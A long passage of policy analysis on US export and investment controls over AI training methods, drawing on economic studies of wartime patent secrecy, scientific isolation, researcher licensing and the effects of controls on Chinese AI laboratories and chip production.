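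Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the flat ban to the speed of AI development, which had made any single compute threshold a poor test of whether a model was advanced. A company could also use the compute-saving method to stay below the threshold, as it could with the entry for model weights, and American investors who had been barred from investing in it would then only have to notify the Treasury.

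A flat ban avoids this, and it spares officials from defining a valuable technique, which BIS has failed to do since 2018. They need only decide whether a company is Chinese and whether it develops AI. But the rule would be very broad. By Rhodium Group's reading, an AI system would include anything that runs on a model, such as a delivery drone or an industrial robot. Many of the banned investments would not have transferred any useful knowledge about training models. The government would also lose information, because investors do not file notices about prohibited deals.

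### How much expertise went with the money?

Reuters' *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms* summarises a count by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that 167 American investors took part in 401 Chinese AI deals between 2015 and 2021. The deals raised about $40 billion, or 37 percent of all funding for Chinese AI companies in those years. That total includes money from Chinese and other investors, and the American share is unknown.

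About 91 percent of the American deals were at the venture capital stage, when a young company is most likely to want help with hiring and management. This partly supports the Treasury's theory, since these deals gave investors an opportunity to offer advice. But the number of deals does not show whether investors gave any, or whether the advice improved a model.

Investors that are technology companies seem more likely to pass on technical knowledge. Qualcomm's investment arm took part in 13 of the deals and Intel's in 11, together at most 6 percent of the total. Both companies make chips, so they may have known more about running models efficiently than about training them.

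Most of the decline in American investment in China happened before the 2025 rule existed. Rhodium Group (2020) estimated that American venture investors put $1.3 billion into China in the first half of 2020, down more than 90 percent from $15 billion in the peak half-year. These figures cover all industries, but they make it unlikely that the rule ended a large flow of money or advice.

The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the rule's first 21 months, or roughly five a month, for chips and AI combined. The low number could mean that the rule discouraged investors, that few still wanted to invest, or that some investors did not report their deals. The Treasury says it has been watching for deals that investors should have reported or avoided.

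Comparing Chinese laboratories that had American investors with similar ones that did not would provide better evidence. The theory would look much stronger if those with American investors had hired more engineers from American companies or matched new American methods sooner. Officials could also ask former investors what help they gave, which would be easier than finding out what two engineers said to each other.

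### Other money and other addresses

According to the Congressional Research Service, American business groups have warned that foreign companies will replace American ones in China. This is plausible for capital, and a Chinese laboratory that loses an American investor may find a Chinese one. European investors have not been a large source of replacement money so far. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found that they took part in 3.7 percent of AI investments in China between 2017 and 2022.

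The objection is weaker if investors' advice mattered more than their money. A new investor in Shanghai can replace $20 million but may not know the same engineers in San Francisco. The rule would then fail in its purpose only if the new investor had similar connections or the laboratory gained them by hiring Americans directly, which the rule allows.

Congress wants allies to restrict outbound investment too. The COINS Act requires the Treasury to develop a strategy for this and to report on which countries to approach and what obstacles stand in the way. Rhodium Group expects the administration to use its trade agreements to press partners for similar rules on investment and exports. In January 2025, the European Commission asked EU countries to review their investors' foreign deals in AI, chips and quantum technology, but it did not ask them to block any.

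Chinese founders can also move their companies abroad. The current rule treats a company as Chinese if it has its headquarters, legal registration or principal place of business in China, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. The American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus, an AI agent company that left China for Singapore, and Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the investment after the move. The proposed rule would cover companies that do most of their work in China, whatever their official address, and any company whose management a Chinese person can direct through shares, a contract or some other means.

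Suppose a founder who is a Chinese citizen registers a company in Singapore, moves its headquarters there and cuts their stake from 60 percent to 45 percent. If the company has no other Chinese investors, it could fall outside the current rule. The proposed rule would still cover it if the founder kept control of management, or if most of the engineers stayed in Shanghai.

To escape the proposed rule, a company would have to move its work out of China and put someone else in charge. Some supporters of controls might welcome this because the engineers would leave too. The Chinese government would not welcome it, and its response to Meta's purchase of Manus gives founders reason to doubt that it would let them leave. Many companies will probably move only partly, with a chief executive in Singapore, rented servers in Malaysia and engineers in two or three countries. Their American investors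 would then have to decide where the company mainly does its work, and would be fined if the Treasury disagreed.

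## What secrecy costs science and invention

Economists have used patents and scientific papers to measure what happens to research when a government or a political conflict stops people from sharing it. None of these studies concerns AI training methods, but they give a rough idea of how large the losses can be and who bears them.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945 the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in every 25 filed. From 2005 to 2015 the rate was about one in 5,000. The subjects of the wartime orders included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all of the orders on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to study the orders' effects.

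Gross first compared patenting before and after the war among firms that had all received at least one secrecy order, so the comparison was between heavily and lightly affected firms. Going from almost no secrecy to complete secrecy in a field lowered a firm's chance of patenting there by about 27 percentage points in 1946–50 and about 25 points in 1956–60. Small firms reacted most strongly, while firms with wartime government research contracts showed no clear effect. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks this less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

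The second comparison was between long and short periods of secrecy. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared each group with non-secret patents from the same field and year. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940. The difference came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years later, which suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently suppress the original ideas.

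There is good evidence that the orders also kept inventions out of print, as the government wanted. Gross took 1,143 new technical terms from the titles of wartime patents and counted how often they appeared in other patents and in books. Terms from secret patents became much more common from 1945, when the orders ended, but not before. These counts are of little use for judging whether the orders stopped spies, and Gross left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet agents had penetrated.

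An AI company under a secrecy rule would probably lose less than these firms did. Many of them could not sell the secret invention at all. The chemical maker Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, for example, contained almost no terms from secret patents. The company with the compute-saving method could still use it and sell access to the resulting model. A small firm that makes its money by licensing techniques or selling training data would be closer to the position of the wartime firms.

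### Secrecy orders since 1951

The patent office has continued to issue secrecy orders in peacetime under the Invention Secrecy Act. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Because inventors cannot cite a patent while it is secret, they examined the older patents that each secret invention built on. If secrecy slows a line of research, fewer new inventions should build on those older patents too.

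The study compared 505 patents placed under secrecy orders with 1,244 others from the same fields and years. Both groups had received the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order, and all the orders in the main analysis lasted more than three years. While the orders were in force, the secret patents received an average of 2.33 further citations and the others 3.72. The main estimate is a fall in citations of about 40 percent, although another statistical method gives 29 percent. The gap remained five years after the secret patents became public.

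Citations also fell among companies that did no research for the Defense Department, and in fields where the office had issued no secrecy orders. This suggests that the decline didn't happen only because inventors in sensitive fields stopped filing patents. The decline was largest among inventors more than 500 kilometres away. Those nearby could presumably pick up much of the knowledge in other ways, as AI researchers in San Francisco may do now.

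The total loss depends on how much research a rule covers. If a rule covered 5 percent of AI research and follow-on work in that area fell by 40 percent, the field would lose 2 percent of its follow-on work. If the rule covered half the field, the same drop would mean a loss of 20 percent.

Even the 2 percent estimate may be too high for a rule limited to company secrets. The inventors in the study had applied for patents and expected to disclose their work until the government stopped them, whereas a leading AI laboratory was not going to publish its best training method. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to voluntary secrecy. The estimate is more relevant to a born-secret law, which would also cover university groups that wanted to publish.

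The results are also hard to apply to AI, where research is published much faster. Secrecy orders of less than a year had no measurable effect, but in those years the patent office did not publish a patent until it was granted, typically after about 23 months, so a short order did not delay publication. AI researchers often post a paper within days of finishing it, so a year of secrecy would delay publication by about a year.

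### When science split in 1914

The First World War divided scientists in Britain, France and later the United States from those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger examined papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of domestic work. Citations of foreign work from before the war did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new research rather than refusing to cite it.

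The study measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had depended on leading research from the other camp with fields that had depended on research at home. After 1914, the output of American biochemists, who had relied on foreign work, fell by about 30 percent relative to that of American biologists, who had not. Output fell most among the most productive scientists. Losing access to the top 1 percent of research reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3 or 5 percent.

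Supporters of controls can also cite this result, because it suggests that a country can slow a rival by withholding a few excellent results, without restricting the whole field. But Chinese laboratories could still read everything Americans published, and they have never had regular access to American companies' secrets. Controlling those secrets would therefore deprive them of much less than the biochemists lost because of the war. American researchers would suffer a similar loss only if China withheld its own best work in return.

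### Scientists with ties to China

More recent studies deal with suspicion and investigations rather than formal secrecy. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. The same year, the Justice Department started its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage.

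Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with scientists in China with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After 2018 the first group's publications fell by 2.1 percent relative to the second's, and citations of their work fell by 10.1 percent. The decline began before the pandemic. Several scientists said in interviews that they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners, and that changing topics had set them back somewhat.

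Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, made a similar comparison across science and engineering. They matched 6,926 scientists who had collaborated with China with 13,685 who had collaborated elsewhere. The first group later received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the second. In the larger sample, 8 percent of those with Chinese collaborators had stopped publishing by the end of 2021, compared with 5 percent of the others, and those who stopped were concentrated in fields that included engineering and computing. Scientists who switched topics generally lost less funding, except in the most sensitive fields.

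These effects extended well beyond the people under investigation. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used names to identify ethnically Chinese researchers and compared them with others before and after 2016, when US-China relations worsened. Ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and the fall was larger among those from top universities. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive. The changes also affected people who were probably Chinese Americans, whom a deemed-export rule would not cover.

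Chinese scientists cited recent leading American research less often, which a supporter of controls might count as a benefit. But Flynn and colleagues found little or no fall in the output of researchers in China who had relied on American research. Jia and colleagues found signs that Chinese life science suffered too, so it is unclear how evenly the two countries shared the damage.

The studies measure the combined effects of investigations, visa policy and public hostility, and they follow people who publish. An AI company could protect its foreign staff from some of these effects by handling their licences and paying them well. The results are still a reason to expect a nationality rule to deter more people than it legally restricts.

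### How many researchers a licence rule would touch

Figures on foreign researchers often mix up three groups: people born abroad, people without citizenship or a green card, and Chinese citizens. Only the second group counts as foreign persons under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For example, IFP's *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) reports that 25 of 42 top American AI companies had a founder born abroad, but many of those founders may now be citizens.

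The best-known figures on international students are also old. ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025) still uses data from 2012 to 2021, when temporary visa holders earned between 25 and 40 percent of advanced science and engineering degrees. A more recent estimate, from Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025), is that international students make up nearly half of graduate enrolment in many technical fields.

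That share may be falling. International graduate enrolment dropped 12 percent in autumn 2025, according to PBS's *Foreign enrollment at U.S. colleges holds steady despite Trump's visa crackdown*, though the number of recent graduates staying on temporary work permission rose. CSET's older estimate that about 90 percent of international AI doctoral graduates take American jobs may need revising too. *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) reports that foreign physicists who graduated in 2025 left at nearly double the previous year's rate.

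Company figures are less precise. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Meta received about 6,300 approvals for H-1B skilled-worker visas in 2025. H-1B workers are foreign persons, but the total covers every kind of job at Meta, and most of them would never see a training method.

As a rough estimate, about 390 researchers in a laboratory of 1,000 would be foreign persons, and about 130 of those would come from China. This assumes that 59 percent of the researchers were born abroad, the same share as among American computer scientists with doctorates in an older CSET figure reported by Hu, and that a third of those born abroad have since become citizens or green card holders. It also assumes that about a third of the foreign persons come from China, as Flynn and colleagues say is the case for visa holders in American science and engineering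 doctoral programmes.

| Rule covering the laboratory's main methods | Researchers affected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Export licence for Chinese citizens | 130 |
| Export licence for all foreign persons | 390 |
| Security clearance limited to US citizens | 490 |

Even under the narrowest rule, if the 130 people who needed a licence were spread at random among teams of ten, about three quarters of the teams would include at least one of them. The laboratory could group them into fewer teams, but it would then have to assign people to projects partly by citizenship.

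If half the graduate students in a university department are international and a third of those are Chinese, a China-only rule would cover about one student in six, though the fundamental-research exclusion would exempt most of their work.

Deterring international students could do more harm in the long run. CSET counted about 3,000 international doctoral graduates a year in AI-related fields, of whom perhaps 1,000 were Chinese. If a licence rule put students off as much as the tensions after 2016 did, the United States would train about 150 fewer of them each year.

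### Safety research and outside scrutiny

The same rules would affect people who look for faults in AI systems. Under a control on training methods, they could still test a finished model, but explaining why it misbehaves often requires knowing how its developer trained it.

The compute-saving method could cause a fault. Suppose the small model that scores the training text marks down passages in which someone admits uncertainty, so the large model is not trained on them and becomes overconfident. The company might not catch this in testing. If each research group studying the method had a 20 percent chance of noticing the problem within a year, the chance that at least one of ten independent groups noticed it would be 89 percent. In practice the groups would share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller.

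An export control would not cause this loss while the company was already keeping the method secret. The control would matter once the company wanted help from, for example, a Chinese safety researcher at an American university. The company would need a licence to show that person the method in confidence but not to publish it for everyone, so the rule would obstruct the more cautious way of sharing.

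Secrecy also makes safety claims harder to check. If a laboratory reports that a new training method makes models more honest, an outside group has to train one model with the method and one without it to check this. If the laboratory withholds its settings and the group cannot reproduce the result, outsiders cannot tell whether the claim was wrong or the group used poor settings. Other laboratories may then ignore a method that works or rely on one that does not.

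BIS could exempt information about faults and safeguards, but the same experiments often produce both safety results and better models. A study of which training text makes a model honest might also show which text a developer can leave out to save computation. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a safeguard fails helps attackers until the developer fixes the safeguard, and a developer that sees the questions in a safety test can train its model to pass the test. Brief confidentiality makes sense in both cases if qualified outsiders can still examine the work.

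Classification would make Kokotajlo's plan for 10,000 outside researchers difficult to carry out. If they had the same mix of nationalities as the laboratory in the table, limiting clearances to citizens would exclude about 4,900 of them, and the rest would have to pass background checks before starting.

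## Do controls speed up innovation in the targeted country?

Critics of export controls argue that they backfire, because a country that can no longer buy a technology learns to make its own. A control may well lead firms in the targeted country to spend more on research and file more patents, but it backfires only if the country ends up more advanced than it would have been without the control.

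If a control set Chinese laboratories back a year, but the extra effort it provoked made them advance 10 percent faster from then on, they would need ten years to get back to where they would have been without the control. If it set them back only four months, they would need 40 months. A control on a training method would probably delay a rival by months, so it would not take much extra effort to cancel the benefit.

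### How a control could help its target

The most direct benefit is a protected market. When American suppliers have to leave, Chinese suppliers gain their customers and can spend the revenue on better products. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes growing use of Chinese AI processors, a rising market share for Chinese makers of chip equipment, and national and provincial programmes to support the industry. A foreign ban helps officials argue for spending on these programmes, though some of the money may go to products that never become competitive.

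Restrictions on foreign researchers can lead them to take their expertise home. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his US security clearance in 1950, left for China in 1955 and became a leader of its missile programme. A clearance or licence rule for AI research could give Chinese engineers at American laboratories a similar reason to leave.

A shortage of chips can also make engineers use the ones they have more carefully. Gupta and colleagues point out that American university laboratories use many of the same techniques as Tencent because they are short of chips too.

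### Customers who went elsewhere

In 1999 the United States began to license commercial communications satellites as if they were weapons, after investigations into whether American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets. A European manufacturer responded by selling satellites without American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. By the industry's own figures, the American share of satellite exports fell from about three quarters in the mid-1990s to about a quarter a decade later. Congress allowed looser rules in 2013, but not for China.

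The control was not the only cause, since those figures start several years before it and the telecommunications industry slumped in 2001. The main winners were also European. The case is good evidence that a country can lose sales by acting alone, but weak evidence that the targeted country becomes more inventive.

Something similar happened with chipmaking equipment. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) studied monthly trade around four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, while equipment exports to China from other producing countries rose by an average of 66.2 percent, or roughly $11 billion a year. China was already subsidising its chip industry, but this equipment helped it build the factories that the controls were meant to hold back.

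Lost sales could also leave American firms with less money for research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no such harm from the recent chip controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the study covered 30 firms.

### What happened to Chinese firms

The best evidence that controls increase research comes from a 2007 US rule on exports that might help China's military. A draft covered 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

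Relative to the second group, the first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, its research spending rose by 49.1 percent, and its patent applications rose by 41.3 percent. The Chinese patent office also later granted these firms more patents, so they were probably not just filing copies of foreign inventions. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their related patent applications by 361 percent, though from a very low base of about one application a year for every 50 firms.

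These firms did more research but did not clearly become stronger. Their sales fell by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison group, and their capital by 5.7 percent. When Liu and colleagues compared more closely matched firms, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, but the rise in patents still was.

Studies of the US Entity List give less support to critics of controls. Foreign organisations on the list need a licence for most American goods and technology. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones. Listed firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents, or 14 percent fewer after adjusting for quality based on later citations.

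The entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without American partners, if anything, patented more. After listing, firms worked less with Americans and more with inventors from countries such as Japan and South Korea, but this did not make up for the loss.

Firms that lost access to goods seem to have responded with more research, while firms that lost research partners produced less. This difference matters for AI methods, but the evidence does not isolate the effect of withholding knowledge. Listed firms also lost access to goods and existing working relationships, whereas a Chinese laboratory has never had access to the American company's compute-saving method.

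Other studies of the Entity List disagree about research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that listing raised the research intensity of Chinese manufacturers by 16.58 percent the next year, partly through government subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research intensity or total research spending in data from 2015 to 2022. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found that controls harmed innovation at first but led firms to spend more on their own research in the long run.

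Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise even when a firm spends less on research. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing cut revenue by 58 percent and employment by 33 percent, though it did not generally drive firms out of business. Suppose a firm with revenue of $100 million spends $10 million on research. If its revenue fell by 58 percent, it could cut research spending to about $4.9 million and still report a 16.6 percent rise in intensity. The studies used different samples, so this may not explain the earlier result.

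### The chip controls since 2022

DeepSeek is the usual example of scarcity encouraging better methods. To comply with US rules, Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market with slower connections to other chips. In its December 2024 report on its V3 model, DeepSeek described programming part of each H800 to manage the traffic between chips. American laboratories with better chips had less need for this. But DeepSeek also saved computation by using 8-bit numbers for much of the training, which any laboratory with suitable chips would want to do.

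*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Brookings argument that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing developers to use computing power more efficiently. The controls may have had that effect, but DeepSeek's engineers would presumably have been just as capable with more chips. The company also published much of what it learned, so American laboratories could use it.

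Chinese laboratories may also have responded to the chip controls by sharing more of their work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) uses data on model releases, software development, papers and patents to link the controls to the growth of open AI work in China. Both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the controls tightened, so the timing does not show that the controls caused this growth. If Chinese laboratories do share more, only one of them has to find a withheld method before the rest can use it.

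China is also replacing some American chips with its own. The technology site TechNode reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek was using Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to serve substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a finished model is generally easier than training one, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

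China still has much less computing power than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment at one of China's largest AI data centres to estimate how much power its computers could use. From that, they worked out how many chips it probably held. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2. The uncertainty is large, but even the top of their range, 141,000, is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

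The gap in chip production is also wide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. China can therefore make rapid progress in replacing an import and still be far behind.

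Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on how China responds. The table gives the ratio of computing power in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms.

| US policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese firms renting from US cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

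If Chinese chipmaking grew at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement would widen the American lead. If strict enforcement itself caused the quick growth, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. Even then, strict enforcement would make the lead larger in the meantime, at 12 to 1 in 2027 instead of 7 to 1.

### A small gap between models

The gap between finished models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best models that companies sell access to. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed American model had first reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot released the weights in November, the lag was 64 days. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025.

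Other measures are less favourable to Chinese laboratories. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. Raschka adds that companies may have had better models privately before releasing them.

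It is also hard to say how much of the lag comes from the chip controls. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, although the controls don't restrict Amazon from buying chips. Many companies choose not to release the weights of their best models.

A three-month lag is still impressive for laboratories with far less computing power. Better methods probably explain part of why the lag is so short, but smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and distillation may also have helped. None of these explanations proves that the controls made Chinese laboratories more advanced than they would have been with free access to American chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Chinese laboratories could have used the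 same efficient methods on those chips.

### Why withheld methods may be different

Satellites and chips are sold to customers, so export controls on them can create demand for foreign substitutes. The company with the compute-saving method does not sell it, so an export control would not create a market for a Chinese substitute. Training data is an exception, because Chinese laboratories now buy it from American firms, and a ban like the one Dagher proposes could shift much of that spending to Chinese competitors.

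The cotton industry is an old example of the difference. Britain banned exports of textile machinery and know-how during the first industrial revolution, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the bans as wholly unsuccessful in keeping the technology from rivals. People could carry the knowledge abroad, as Samuel Slater did when he left for the United States in 1789 and helped build a cotton mill from memory. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that a wartime blockade encouraged French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning. The blockade kept out British goods, so French spinners had less competition.

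News that a secret method works can also help a rival, as the Corson panel pointed out. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* argues that R1 did not fully match OpenAI's reasoning models on the tasks the paper examined, and that open models still had not done so 11 months after o1 appeared. Knowing that a method exists may therefore be enough to start a successful project but not to catch up.

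Chip controls give laboratories that cannot buy more chips a strong reason to look for ways to use fewer. A control on compute-saving methods would therefore aim to keep secret the same methods that chip controls encourage Chinese engineers to find. It would not add to the chip shortage, but it could prompt Beijing to fund the search or Chinese engineers to return home.

China may also depend less on American research than it once did. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) describes this trend, based on matching 6.4 million Chinese patents to scientific papers that used the same technical phrases. This weakens the case for restricting published research, but it is less relevant to unpublished training methods, which would not appear in those papers.

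### A test of the two views

The critics' best argument is that controls cause only a temporary delay but lead the targeted country to develop lasting skills. Chinese laboratories have learned to train good models with limited computing power, and they will keep that advantage when better Chinese chips arrive. Supporters can reply that those laboratories already had strong reasons to improve, including competition with one another, and would be further ahead today if they had also had the chips. In the case of controls on methods, they can add that firms cut off from American research partners became less inventive.

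A test modeled on the 2007 study would be better than patent counts or the current gap between models, neither of which can settle this question. If BIS published a draft list of AI techniques and then dropped some of them, researchers could follow Chinese progress for several years on both the techniques it kept and those it dropped. The comparison would be reasonably fair because the draft would have revealed that both groups were valuable. Researchers could measure how much computing power Chinese laboratories saved by using their own version of each technique.

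If controls work as supporters hope, Chinese laboratories should fall behind on the listed techniques and stay behind. If controls backfire, the laboratories' progress on listed techniques should at first be slower than their progress on unlisted ones, but should eventually overtake it. If research spending rose but progress on listed techniques never pulled ahead, that would mean only that the controls had made Chinese laboratories work harder.
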